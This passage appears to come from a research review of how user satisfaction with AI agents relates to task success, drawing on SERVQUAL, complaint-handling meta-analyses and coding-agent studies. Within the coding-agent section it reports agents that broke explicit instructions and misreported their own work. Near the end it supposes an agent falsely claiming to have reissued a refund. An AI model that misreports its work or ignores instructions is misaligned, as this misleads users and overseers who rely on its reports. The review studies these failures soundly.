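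The simulated user's answers also caused failures. It added details that weren't in the task in 78% of its answers, and 9% of its answers contradicted the task. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the site only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. With the original wording, the agent didn't ask and passed. Forcing the agent to ask a question also lowered completion from 0.583 to 0.472 on action tasks with the original wording, although those instructions were already complete. Some of the failures therefore come from the simulated user and don't show that questions are useless.

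Information from the user helps much more when the task depends on it. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built 516 tasks in which the agent has to clarify a request, report that it is impossible or get approval before acting. They removed specific facts from the instructions, such as which of several shirts to return, and gave them to a simulated user. If the agent asks about anything else, this user deflects the question instead of inventing an answer. The checker can test both whether the agent obtained the missing facts and whether it finished the task.

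GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of these tasks, and 78.1% when the researchers supplied the missing information. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% without that help. A checker designed this way can count a pause for approval as correct, but only if its designers anticipated that the user would want one.

### How much work the user has to do

Even when the checker tests exactly what the user asked for, getting there may take too much effort. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, studied this with Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. They had 60 people use it on a phone to control the device, search the web, and plan things like a holiday through a series of spoken requests. After each task, participants said whether they had completed it, how satisfied they were and whether it had taken a lot of effort.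 The correlations with satisfaction were:

| Type of task | Completion | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the phone | 0.59 | −0.64 |
| Web search | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| Spoken search over several requests | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| All tasks | 0.18 | −0.75 |

Completion mattered for tasks like making a call, which either works or doesn't. In the search tasks, effort was much more strongly related to satisfaction. Participants judged completion themselves, so this result also complicates the idea that satisfaction depends mainly on whether users think the task succeeded.

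There are reasons to be cautious about this contrast. Most participants completed the web searches, and a measure that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with satisfaction. The completion measure may also be faulty, since better speech recognition was correlated with less completion (−0.22), when it should have helped. And because each person rated effort and satisfaction at the same time, someone annoyed with Cortana might have remembered the task as harder than it was. The number of queries is less prone to this bias, and in web search, satisfaction fell sharply when the first query didn't produce the answer. The participants were mostly young computer scientists at one company, so other users might tolerate more or less effort.

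A success score can leave out much of the work users do to correct a coding agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers working on their own projects. A model judge gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Yet in about half of all turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it. Users saved only 59.4% of the agents' code to their projects. Some of the corrections are probably a normal part of programming, because people often work out what they want by seeing a first version.

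In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%. Some episodes fell into more than one category. For example, a developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that keeps scrolling.

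About 90% of the episodes created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. This figure is approximate because the model that judged severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. Even so, it suggests that testing only the finished code would miss most of the harm. Both coding studies measured the extra work, but neither measured developers' satisfaction, so they don't show how that work affects ratings.

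### Whether long conversations cause dissatisfaction

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, related the course of about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant to the participants' ratings of them on a five-point scale. To measure repetition and drift, they turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how far apart the messages were.

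Each additional turn went with a rating about 0.08 points lower, so five extra turns would mean a drop of nearly 0.4. Repetition was more clearly linked to lower satisfaction. Satisfaction was about half a point lower when the similarity between the assistant's two most alike replies in a conversation was 0.1 higher. This fits the experience of using an assistant that gets stuck and repeats its answer.

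The results for drift are harder to interpret than those for turn counts and repetition, which are safer evidence. The distance between the conversation as a whole and the user's goal had a non-linear relationship with satisfaction, so more drift wasn't simply worse. The average distance between the assistant's replies and the goal had a positive coefficient. Taken literally, this means people preferred replies that were further from what they had asked for, but the paper describes satisfied users as having goal-oriented conversations. Both could be true if an assistant that keeps restating the goal makes no progress towards it.

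Longer conversations may leave users less satisfied because hard problems take more turns and are more likely to end badly, even if users don't mind the extra turns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, found signs of this in 378 real coding conversations. Fixing bugs was the main task in 12% to 15% of conversations with two to four turns, but in more than a quarter of those with five or six. Satisfaction fell as conversations got longer. Zhang and colleagues think the early answers missed what users needed, so users had to take more turns to correct them.

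On that account, length is mostly a symptom. However, a language model supplied the satisfaction scores, and the researchers treated words such as "no" and "don't" as signs of dissatisfaction when they reviewed the scores. A conversation full of corrections would therefore tend to score badly however the user felt overall.

Gooding and Grefenstette found that extra turns went with lower satisfaction in troubleshooting (about 0.11 points per turn) and learning, but they found no such linear relationship in creative work. If users disliked extra turns in themselves, satisfaction should have fallen in creative work too. It seems more likely that users mind the turns they spend getting the agent back on track. PARADISE made a similar distinction by counting repair utterances separately from the total.

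Conversation length also depends partly on the agent. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that in simulated complaints, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to have longer conversations than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-32B, and that more turns didn't necessarily bring a resolution closer. If some of those turns are avoidable, a better agent could save users effort on the same task. But a conversation may also be short because the user gave up, as some OpenHands users may have done with GPT-5.

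To separate cause from symptom, an experiment would have to keep the task and the result the same and vary how much the user has to do. The forced-question test came close. It used identical requests but added about nine steps per run, and the agent asked an average of 2.4 questions. But Li and colleagues report only the effect on completion, and their users were simulated, so the extra questions didn't take up anyone's time.

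## Expectations and service quality in the SERVQUAL model

Two customers can put in the same effort and get the same result, yet rate a service differently because one expected more. Marketing researchers have studied this for decades, mostly in services that people provide, such as banking and repairs.

In 1980, the marketing researcher Richard Oliver proposed that satisfaction depends on what customers expect and on how the service compares with those expectations. He called a mismatch "disconfirmation", which is positive if the service is better than expected and negative if it is worse. Expectations set a baseline for satisfaction, and disconfirmation moves satisfaction above or below it. High expectations can therefore increase satisfaction by raising the baseline, or reduce it by making disappointment more likely.

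### Five gaps between customers and companies

Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1985), in *A Conceptual Model of Service Quality and Its Implications for Future Research*, tried to explain where such mismatches come from. They interviewed 14 executives at a bank, a credit card company, a securities broker and a repair firm, and held 12 focus groups with people who used these kinds of services. From the interviews they identified five gaps:

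| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. What customers expect and what managers think they expect | Privacy came up in every banking and brokerage focus group, but executives rarely mentioned it. |
| 2. What managers think customers expect and the standards they set | The repair firm knew that customers wanted quick repairs, but demand peaked in summer, when its staff wanted holidays. |
| 3. The standards and the service delivered | Companies set targets such as answering 90% of calls within ten seconds, but staff didn't always meet them. |
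| 4. The service delivered and what the company tells customers | A broker made its staff wait 48 hours before trading on new information but didn't tell customers about the rule. |
| 5. The service customers expect and the service they perceive | A man expected his bank to cash his pay cheque, and it refused. |

In the model, the fifth gap is the customer's judgement of quality, which is a function of the other four gaps. Parasuraman and colleagues didn't specify or test this function, so the model is a set of hypotheses based on interviews.

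In this model, a checker like the one in τ-bench covers only the third gap, because it tests whether the agent met the standard written for the task. Any of the other gaps can leave a user dissatisfied even when the task succeeds. The unexplained fee in the flight example could come from the first gap, if the airline didn't realise that customers want fees explained. If a company advertises instant refunds, an agent that correctly issues a refund can still disappoint the customer when the money takes a week to arrive.

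The man with the pay cheque is a similar case. The cheque was postdated by one day, and another member of the focus group pointed out that the law prevented the bank from cashing it. He replied that nobody at the bank had explained this, so he had assumed the bank was unwilling to help rather than unable. Another participant rated a repair as excellent because the repairman fixed her appliance and explained what had gone wrong and how she could fix it herself next time. These are only anecdotes, but in both cases the explanation, or the lack of one, affected the customer's opinion separately from the result.

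### The SERVQUAL questionnaire

The same researchers then developed a questionnaire to measure the fifth gap. Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1988), in *SERVQUAL*, began with 97 statements about ten aspects of service that had come up in the focus groups. They tested these on 200 people in a shopping mall and removed statements that didn't fit well with the others on the same aspect. They then gave the remaining 34 to four new samples of 200 customers each, from a bank, a credit card company, an appliance repair firm and a long-distance telephone company. Using factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, they arrived at 22 statements in five groups, or dimensions:

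| Dimension | Meaning | Statements | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Delivering the promised service dependably and accurately | 5 | "XYZ is dependable." |
| Responsiveness | Helping customers willingly and promptly | 4 | "Employees of XYZ are not always willing to help customers." |
| Assurance | Being knowledgeable and polite, and inspiring trust | 4 | "You can trust employees of XYZ." |
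| Empathy | Giving customers caring, individual attention | 5 | "XYZ does not give you individual attention." |
| Tangibles | The look of the premises, equipment and staff | 4 | "XYZ has up-to-date equipment." |

Customers respond to each statement twice on a scale from 1 to 7. First they say what companies of this kind should offer (the expectation, E), and then how well it describes the company in question (the perception, P). The researchers reverse the ratings for negatively worded statements. The quality score for each statement is:

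Q = P − E

Scores therefore run from −6 to +6. The researchers average them within each dimension, and then average the five dimensions for an overall score.

In SERVQUAL, "expectation" means what customers think a company should do, whereas Oliver meant what they predict it will do. Someone who is used to slow chatbots may predict that the next one will be slow but still think it should be quick. A slow reply wouldn't disconfirm that prediction, but it would still get a negative SERVQUAL score.

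SERVQUAL also measures people's opinions of a company in general, so its results are closer to overall satisfaction than to satisfaction with a single transaction. Some focus group participants were satisfied with a particular service but did not think the company was good.

Suppose that two customers, Ana and Ben, ask an airline's agent whether they can take a folding bicycle on board. Both get the same correct answer and give the agent the same performance ratings. For simplicity, this invented example uses one statement per dimension, reworded to suit software:

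| | Performance (both) | Ana's expectation | Ana's score | Ben's expectation | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 6 | 7 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| Responsiveness | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 | +1 |
| Assurance | 6 | 7 | −1 | 5 | +1 |
| Empathy | 4 | 6 | −2 | 3 | +1 |
| Tangibles | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| Average | 5.2 | 6.4 | −1.2 | 4.4 | +0.8 |

A checker would pass both conversations, but Ana's score is two points lower than Ben's, entirely because she expected more. An unchanged agent's average score could also fall over time if its users came to expect more.

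### The dimension that best predicted overall quality

In the 1988 study, customers also rated their company's overall quality as excellent, good, fair or poor. Parasuraman and colleagues used regression to find how well each dimension predicted that rating when the other four were held constant:

| | Bank | Credit card | Repair | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
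| Assurance | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Responsiveness | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Tangibles | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Share of variation explained | 28% | 27% | 52% | 37% |

A coefficient of 0.39 means that a reliability score one standard deviation higher went with an overall rating 0.39 standard deviations higher. Reliability had the largest coefficient at all four companies, and at every company except the credit card firm it exceeded the other four coefficients combined. Empathy had the smallest, but this probably understates its importance. On its own, empathy had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.40 with overall quality, and it overlapped with reliability and assurance, so their coefficients may include some of its effect.

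SERVQUAL is poor evidence that an agent's manner matters more than its accuracy. Reliability, the dimension closest to correctness, was the best predictor of overall quality ratings. The other four dimensions concern something other than dependable results, but that doesn't mean that together they matter more.

But reliability isn't the same as task success. Two of the five reliability statements are about doing things on time, one is about dependability in general, and one is about manner (whether the company is "sympathetic and reassuring" when customers have problems). Only the statement about keeping accurate records resembles what a database check tests, and the researchers later removed it. Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1994), in *Alternative Scales for Measuring Service Quality*, found that answers to it didn't fit well with answers to the other reliability statements, and reasoned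 that customers struggle to judge a company's records because they can rarely see them.

This may help explain why reliability predicted quality so well in 1988, while a checker's verdict hardly predicts ratings of AI agents. Each SERVQUAL customer rated both the reliability they had perceived and the overall quality. They were also judging a company they had used in the previous three months, and some may have had time to discover mistakes. The people who played customers on τ-bench could judge only from a single conversation.

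Customers may be unable to judge some qualities of a service even after using it, such as whether a car really needed new brake linings. In their 1985 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues called these qualities "credence properties", a term they borrowed from economists. They suggested that people rely instead on what they can experience, including courtesy and communication. The tutoring student who gave 10 out of 10 to a wrong answer may have done the same.

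### Whether a correct result earns any credit

Customers may also take correctness for granted. In 1984, the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano and his colleagues distinguished several ways a feature can affect satisfaction. "Must-be" qualities, such as working brakes on a car, cause strong dissatisfaction when they are missing but add little satisfaction when they are present. "Attractive" qualities please customers when present but cause no dissatisfaction when missing. For "one-dimensional" qualities, such as acceleration, satisfaction rises and falls with performance.

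In Kano's questionnaire, customers say how they would feel if a product had a feature and how they would feel if it didn't. A feature is a must-be for customers who expect it and would dislike its absence. Sending the right amount to the right card is plausibly a must-be for a refund agent.

If correctness is a must-be quality, users should rate successful conversations mostly on other things and give much lower ratings to failures they notice. The GAUGE readers were as satisfied with failures as with successes, but they may have missed many of the failures, so this result doesn't rule the idea out.

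Because SERVQUAL subtracts expectations from perceptions, a quality that users firmly expect has little room to score above zero. If Ana thinks an agent's reliability should be 7 out of 7, the highest reliability score it can get from her is 0. If Ben thinks 3 is enough for individual attention, an attentive agent can score up to +4.

The 1994 study provides some evidence that customers expect more of a company's reliability than of its tangibles. Parasuraman and colleagues surveyed 3,069 customers of a computer manufacturer, a retail chain and two insurers. For each statement, about a third of them rated the minimum service they would accept, the service they wanted and the service they got, each out of 9. The computer manufacturer's customers rated the service they got at 7.5 for both reliability and tangibles. But the published averages imply that they wanted 8.5 for reliability and would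 accept no less than 7.2, compared with 7.4 and 6.0 for tangibles.

Customers of the retail chain also had their highest minimum for reliability. But at the insurers, the reliability minimum was within about 0.1 of the minimums for responsiveness and assurance. These customers expected high reliability, but they didn't clearly treat it as a different kind of quality.

The 1988 regression can't show whether reliability is a must-be quality either, because it assumes that each extra point of reliability has the same effect. Reliability's large coefficient could come mainly from customers whom the company had let down. To find out, researchers would need to separately estimate the effects of falling short of expectations and of exceeding them.

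### Measuring performance alone

Joseph Cronin and Steven Taylor argued in 1992 that the expectation ratings were unnecessary. Their alternative, SERVPERF, keeps only the performance half of the questionnaire, 22 of the 44 ratings. When they surveyed customers of banks, pest control firms, dry cleaners and fast-food restaurants, performance ratings alone predicted overall quality better than the gap scores did.

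SERVQUAL's own authors found the same in 1994. Among the customers who gave all three ratings, the share of variation in overall quality that each method explained was:

| | Performance alone | Performance minus desired service | Performance minus minimum service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer manufacturer | 74% | 51% | 30% |
| Retail chain | 73% | 55% | 37% |
| Car insurer | 72% | 54% | 24% |
| Life insurer | 86% | 60% | 41% |

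On this evidence, Ana and Ben would probably give the agent more similar star ratings than their SERVQUAL scores suggest. Expectations may still matter, because people may already consider them when deciding whether a reply was prompt enough for a 5. If so, subtracting expectations would count them twice.

Parasuraman and colleagues defended expectation ratings as a way to decide what to improve. With performance ratings alone, the computer manufacturer would see 7.5 for both reliability and tangibles and might spend equally on each. The expectation ratings show that customers were already getting the tangibles they wanted but not the reliability. This is a good reason to collect expectation ratings, but not a reason to subtract them from performance ratings when predicting satisfaction.

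In *The validity of the SERVQUAL and SERVPERF scales*, Carrillat, Jaramillo and Mulki (2007) combined 42 results from 17 studies and found that the two methods predicted overall quality equally well. They therefore recommend SERVQUAL for diagnosing problems and SERVPERF for a shorter survey. The 1994 study is still strong evidence that subtraction can lose information, because the same customers supplied the ratings for both methods.

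Critics also objected that difference scores are statistically unreliable, meaning that they contain too much random error. (This has nothing to do with the reliability dimension.) Subtraction removes whatever the two ratings have in common but keeps the errors in both. If the ratings vary equally, the reliability of the difference is:

(average reliability of the two ratings − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

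If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.8 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.6. The difference scores in the 1994 data were more reliable. Using a more general version of the formula, the researchers found reliabilities above 0.80 for all but two of the 20 combinations of company and dimension, and the lowest was 0.65.

They also asked customers directly how the service compared with what they wanted, which avoids subtracting one rating from another. These answers predicted overall quality better than difference scores did at three of the four companies, but they seemed inflated. Customers said the service exceeded what they wanted on almost every dimension, whereas separate ratings put it below that level on almost every dimension. Some answers were also contradictory when the direct questions covered both the minimum and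 the desired service. At the retail chain, 18.2% of people rated the service further above what they wanted than above the minimum they would accept, compared with 1.8% who made an equivalent mistake with separate ratings.

### Whether there are really five dimensions

In a 1996 review of the criticisms of SERVQUAL, Francis Buttle argued that the number of dimensions varies from one service to another and that statements don't always group as the model predicts. He also objected that the scale concentrates on how a company delivers a service and neglects the outcome.

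The 1994 results partly support him. In two of the three versions of the questionnaire, most of the statements about responsiveness, assurance and empathy formed a single group. The researchers compared a five-dimension model with one that merged these three, once for each company and version. The five-dimension model fitted better in nine of the 12 comparisons and the merged model in one, with no clear difference in the other two. Reliability stayed separate in every version. Customers therefore seem to distinguish dependable service from good treatment more consistently than they distinguish between kinds of good treatment.

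### Scales for AI chatbots and assistants

Several research groups have adapted these ideas to AI. *Developing a service quality scale for artificial intelligence service agents* (Noor, Rao Hill and Troshani, 2022) introduced AISAQUAL, a 26-item scale for chatbots and virtual assistants such as Alexa. Its six dimensions are efficiency, security, availability, enjoyment, access to a human, and anthropomorphism (how humanlike the assistant seems). Like SERVPERF, it uses only performance ratings. The researchers developed it with samples of 211 and 275 users, then tested the final version on another 304.

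Reliability is no longer a separate dimension. When Noor and colleagues analysed the answers, statements about reliability grouped with others about speed and ease of use, and they combined these as "efficiency". One remaining item, on whether the assistant works correctly at the first attempt, fell just below their usual statistical cutoff, but they kept it because of what it covers.

The AISAQUAL validation study compared the scale's scores with users' answers about satisfaction, value for money and loyalty. The scores were related to all three, but the same people answered every question in one survey, and nobody checked whether the assistants had done what users asked. The results therefore show that people who rate an assistant highly also say they are satisfied with it.

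Noor and colleagues also describe anthropomorphism as a key driver of quality because its coefficient was 0.89, but the coefficients for efficiency (0.91) and enjoyment (0.87) were almost the same. The coefficient measures how closely a dimension follows the overall quality score, so it doesn't establish that making an assistant more humanlike would improve users' opinion of it.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2022) interviewed 47 customers and people from 55 organisations to develop a more detailed scale for AI chatbots, with 18 components in seven groups. They also tested it against customers' satisfaction and perceived value.

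In the more recent *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*, Gu and Wang (2026) asked 20 experts in China to choose and weight quality measures for chatbots that give medical advice. The resulting scale has 17 indicators in five groups, with human-likeness in place of empathy. Gu and Wang excluded diagnostic accuracy because patients generally lack the knowledge to judge it. That makes sense for a patient questionnaire, but a chatbot that repeats the same wrong diagnosis in clear language could still score well.

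Gu and Wang kept the name "reliability" but define it as the ability to inspire trust and confidence, which was part of assurance in the 1988 scale. Its high weight (0.237, just behind assurance at 0.239) therefore isn't further evidence that dependable results matter most. The weights also come from experts who agreed only moderately, and no patients have tested the scale yet.

None of these scales was validated against independently verified task success. Satrio and Fitrianah (2026), in *Complexity aware cascade architecture for improving user satisfaction in conversational AI*, came closer by measuring both service quality and task completion. They randomly assigned 150 people to one of three chatbots that answered questions about essential oils. The simplest used a conventional language-understanding program, the next could also search documents, and the most advanced added a large language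 model. Participants tried five tasks, then answered 16 questions based on SERVQUAL and reported whether they had completed all the tasks, completed only some, or run into many problems.

| Chatbot | Said they completed every task | Median quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 24% | 1.13 |
| With document search | 68% | 1.84 |
| With a large language model | 86% | 2.42 |

The better chatbots did better on both measures, but across all 150 people the correlation between completion and quality was only 0.297. Even that seems to come from differences between the chatbots. Satrio and Fitrianah report that using a more advanced chatbot correlated at 0.748 with quality and 0.490 with completion. After controlling for how advanced the chatbot was, the correlation between completion and quality is about −0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among people who used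 the same chatbot, those who said they had completed more tasks apparently didn't rate it any higher.

This is surprising, because participants judged completion themselves and should have known about any failure they reported. But the completion question had only three possible answers, and most people who used the best chatbot chose the same one, so there was little variation to explain. The quality scores are also puzzling, because even the best chatbot scored below the midpoint of the stated 1 to 5 scale, although 86% of its users said they had completed everything.

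## Fair treatment after something goes wrong

SERVQUAL measures customers' views of a company's service in general. Other marketing researchers study service recovery, which is what a company does after something goes wrong for a customer. They often explain satisfaction by how fair the customer thinks the company's response was.

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and owes a passenger a refund. She gets the full fare back, but only after five agents have transferred her, and the last one tells her rudely that she should have read the conditions. Researchers distinguish three kinds of fairness in a case like this:

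| Kind of justice | What the customer judges | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Whether the outcome makes up for the failure | Probably fair, because she got the whole fare back |
| Procedural | Whether the process was easy, flexible and prompt, and gave her some control | Unfair, because of the five transfers |
| Interactional | Whether staff were polite and honest, and explained things | Unfair, because of the rude reply |

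A checker that inspects the payment record would pass this case. The passenger might be less sure that the outcome was fair, because people compare what they receive with what they put in, including time and effort. After an hour of transfers, getting her own money back may not seem like enough. The three judgements can therefore affect one another. They are also perceptions, so another customer with the same refund might not share them.

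### From the company's response to loyalty

Gelbrich and Roschk (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses*, tested whether a company's response to a complaint affects how fair the customer judges the response to be, whether this judgement affects satisfaction, and whether satisfaction affects the customer's intention to come back or recommend the company. They combined the results of 87 studies with 28,826 participants in total. For each pair of variables, such as fair treatment and satisfaction, they averaged the correlations across studies, giving larger samples more weight and correcting for measurement error. They then fitted one model to all the averages.

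They sorted companies' responses into three groups. The table shows how strongly each was related to each kind of perceived fairness:

| Company's response | Fair outcome | Fair treatment | Fair process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Employee behaviour | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Procedures | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

These path coefficients can be read like the regression coefficients for SERVQUAL. Each response had its largest effect on the kind of fairness it most resembles, but the effects extended to other kinds. For example, customers who received compensation also tended to feel that they were treated better, perhaps because they saw the money as a friendly gesture.

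Another possible reason is that Gelbrich and Roschk counted an apology as compensation. They reasoned that a failure can lower customers' self-esteem as well as lose them money, and that an apology restores some of that self-esteem. But their definition of good employee behaviour also includes showing regret, so the two groups overlap. The compensation row therefore doesn't show the effect of money alone.

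The next step of the model runs from the three fairness ratings to satisfaction. Here transaction satisfaction means satisfaction with how the company handled the complaint:

| | Transaction satisfaction | Overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Fair outcome | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Fair treatment | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Fair process | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Share of variation explained | 47% | 63% |

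Outcome fairness was clearly the best predictor of transaction satisfaction. For overall satisfaction, treatment had the largest coefficient, but the difference between 0.41 and 0.31 could easily be chance (p = .27). The data therefore support the claim that treatment matters about as much as the outcome for overall satisfaction, but not that it matters more.

The small coefficients for transaction satisfaction don't mean that badly treated customers were just as happy with how the company handled their complaint. Fair treatment had a correlation of 0.51 with transaction satisfaction. But customers who felt well treated also tended to think the outcome was fair (a correlation of 0.61), and outcome fairness had a correlation of 0.67 with satisfaction. If the model contained only these two kinds of fairness, the coefficient for treatment would be:

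(0.51 − 0.67 × 0.61) / (1 − 0.61²) = 0.16

Adding process fairness, which also overlaps with the other two, lowers it to 0.12. This figure reflects only what treatment explains beyond the other ratings. When three predictors overlap this much, it is hard to tell how much each contributes, and some researchers combine them into a single fairness score.

In the last step, overall satisfaction predicted loyalty, meaning the intention to keep using the company, better than transaction satisfaction did (0.56 compared with 0.30). Transaction satisfaction better predicted whether customers would recommend the company (0.53 compared with 0.20 for overall satisfaction). Perhaps people like to tell others about a problem that a company solved well, but decide whether to return based on all their dealings with it.

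The model is drawn as a causal chain, but it consists mostly of correlations. A customer who already likes an airline may remember its staff as polite and its procedures as reasonable, in which case satisfaction would affect perceived fairness. The loyalty figures also describe what people said they would do, which may differ from what they did.

### A second meta-analysis

Orsingher, Valentini and de Angelis (2009), in *A meta-analysis of satisfaction with complaint handling in services*, found similar results for transaction satisfaction. Across 60 studies, their coefficients were 0.45 for the outcome, 0.25 for treatment and 0.09 for the process. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams drew on much of the same published research.

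All three coefficients in this analysis were statistically significant, even the 0.09, probably mainly because Orsingher and colleagues entered a sample size of 3,214 into their model. Gelbrich and Roschk entered 241, the median size of a single sample, which makes small effects harder to detect. When they left out correlations that they had estimated from other statistics, their coefficients for treatment and process rose to 0.16 and 0.18, and both became significant. Treatment and process therefore probably affect transaction satisfaction, but much less than the outcome does.

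The studies behind these averages also differ widely. Orsingher and colleagues found correlations between outcome fairness and complaint satisfaction ranging from 0.06 to 0.97. Among the studies that measured all three kinds of fairness, satisfaction was most strongly related to fairness of the outcome in 61%, of treatment in 30% and of the process in 9%.

A later meta-analysis of 81 studies suggests that the three kinds of fairness affect customers in different ways. In *A meta-analytic assessment of the effects of perceived justice and emotional response*, Valentini, Orsingher and De Angelis (2011) found that emotions fully explained the link between a fair process and customers' satisfaction with how their complaint was handled. Emotions partly explained the link for fair treatment and did not explain it for a fair outcome. On this evidence, five transfers lower the passenger's rating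 because they make her angry, while an inadequate refund lowers it even if she stays calm.

### What a survey after the chat can detect

Companies often ask for a rating as soon as a chat ends. These results suggest that this rating mostly reflects the outcome the customer perceives. If the agent was rude but issued the refund, the rudeness is more likely to lower the customer's opinion of the company as a whole than the rating given right after the chat.

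A good rating for the episode may also be a poor predictor of satisfaction with the longer relationship. In Gelbrich and Roschk's model, transaction satisfaction had a coefficient of 0.00 for overall satisfaction. The two ratings were correlated at 0.51, but transaction satisfaction didn't improve the prediction once the model included the three fairness ratings. Orsingher and colleagues also found no significant path from complaint satisfaction to overall satisfaction or to the intention to return. However, both meta-analyses compare answers to different questions and don't show how a customer's opinion changes over months or years.

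Customers in the complaint research could judge only the outcome they knew about, as with SERVQUAL's reliability ratings. The research is therefore evidence that people care about results, but not that their ratings show whether an agent achieved them.

### Complaints about money and other complaints

The type of complaint also makes a difference. Gelbrich and Roschk compared failures that cost the customer money with failures that didn't, such as slow service. For transaction satisfaction, the coefficients were:

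| | Complaints about money | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Fair outcome | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Fair treatment | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Fair process | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Outcome fairness had the largest coefficient whether or not customers had lost money. Those who had lost money cared mostly about getting it back and somewhat about how easy that was. Treatment mattered more to those who hadn't, perhaps because there was no obvious sum to repay.

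This comparison rests on only seven samples for money and six for other complaints. Where correlations were missing, the researchers used values from the full set of studies. They also set any negative coefficient to zero, so the zeros aren't precise estimates. There were too few studies to test whether the same contrast holds for overall satisfaction.

The way researchers collect the data may matter just as much. In many experiments, participants read about a failed service and imagine being the customer. In these experiments, the coefficients for overall satisfaction were 0.52 for the outcome and 0.00 for the process, compared with 0.21 and 0.35 in surveys. The experiments used more students, which may explain part of the difference. But someone reading that a refund took five transfers also doesn't have to sit through them, while the size of the refund is easy to notice on the page. People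 who read an AI agent's transcripts are in a similar position, and may also underestimate how much a tedious process would bother them.

### Whether a repaired failure can be better than none

Some marketing researchers have argued that a very good recovery can leave a customer more satisfied than if nothing had gone wrong, which they call the service recovery paradox. For example, a hotel guest whose room isn't ready might get an apology and a free upgrade, and end up happier than a guest whose room was ready on time. One explanation is that the failure lowers the guest's expectations, so a generous response comes as a pleasant surprise.

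de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, combined the studies that had tested this idea. Each compared customers who had experienced a failure and a strong recovery with customers who had experienced no failure, or compared the same customers before and after. A positive correlation means that the recovered customers scored higher:

| | Average correlation | 95% interval | Number of results |
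|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.125 | 0.032 to 0.217 | 18 |
| Intention to buy again | −0.072 | −0.143 to −0.002 | 12 |
| Recommending the company | −0.080 | −0.227 to 0.066 | 6 |
| Opinion of the company's image | −0.084 | −0.282 to 0.113 | 2 |

The paradox therefore has some support for satisfaction, but the effect is small. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.125 corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Recovered customers show no sign of being more likely to return, and they may be slightly less likely. (The paper describes the result for buying again as not significant (p = .068), but its interval lies just below zero.) A company that judged its complaint handling by satisfaction alone could conclude that failures do no harm, even as it loses customers because of them.

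Even the result for satisfaction depends heavily on the hotel studies. The average correlation was 0.495 in four hotel studies, 0.044 in five restaurant studies and −0.057 in nine studies of other services. It was also higher among students (0.184) than among other participants (0.060), though that difference could be due to chance. There are too few studies to separate the effect of the hotel setting from that of other features of the research, and there is little reason to expect the paradox in, say, banking.

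Earlier studies suggest that the paradox is more likely when the failure is minor, is the customer's first with the company, seems to have a temporary cause and was largely outside the company's control. De Matos and colleagues couldn't test these conditions because too few studies had measured them. The conditions are plausible, though. For example, an upgrade is unlikely to please a hotel guest who missed a flight because of a delay at the front desk.

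The conditions would often count against an AI agent. If a chatbot misreads a date, its user may expect it to repeat the mistake, and the company chose to use the chatbot.

### When the repair also fails

De Matos and colleagues use the term "double negative effect" for a failure followed by a bad recovery, which disappoints the customer's expectations of the repair on top of the original failure. A second failure also makes people more likely to blame the company, because they stop seeing the problem as bad luck.

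In a separate analysis of four experiments with poor recoveries, Gelbrich and Roschk found that lower transaction satisfaction was associated with a stronger intention to speak badly of the company (a coefficient of −0.57). The relationship was weaker for overall satisfaction (−0.34). Four experiments are not many, and the participants only said what they would do. The analysis also didn't compare a failed repair with no repair at all, so it can't show how much extra harm the second failure causes.

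A customer may also not notice at the time that an AI agent has failed to fix a problem, for example when it says it has reissued a missing refund but hasn't. A survey at the end of the chat would then record a successful recovery.

### Apologies from chatbots

In the complaint studies, people usually handled the complaints. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) examined what customers want from a machine, in a preregistered experiment with 162 participants. Participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user pointed it out, then chose between two apologies.

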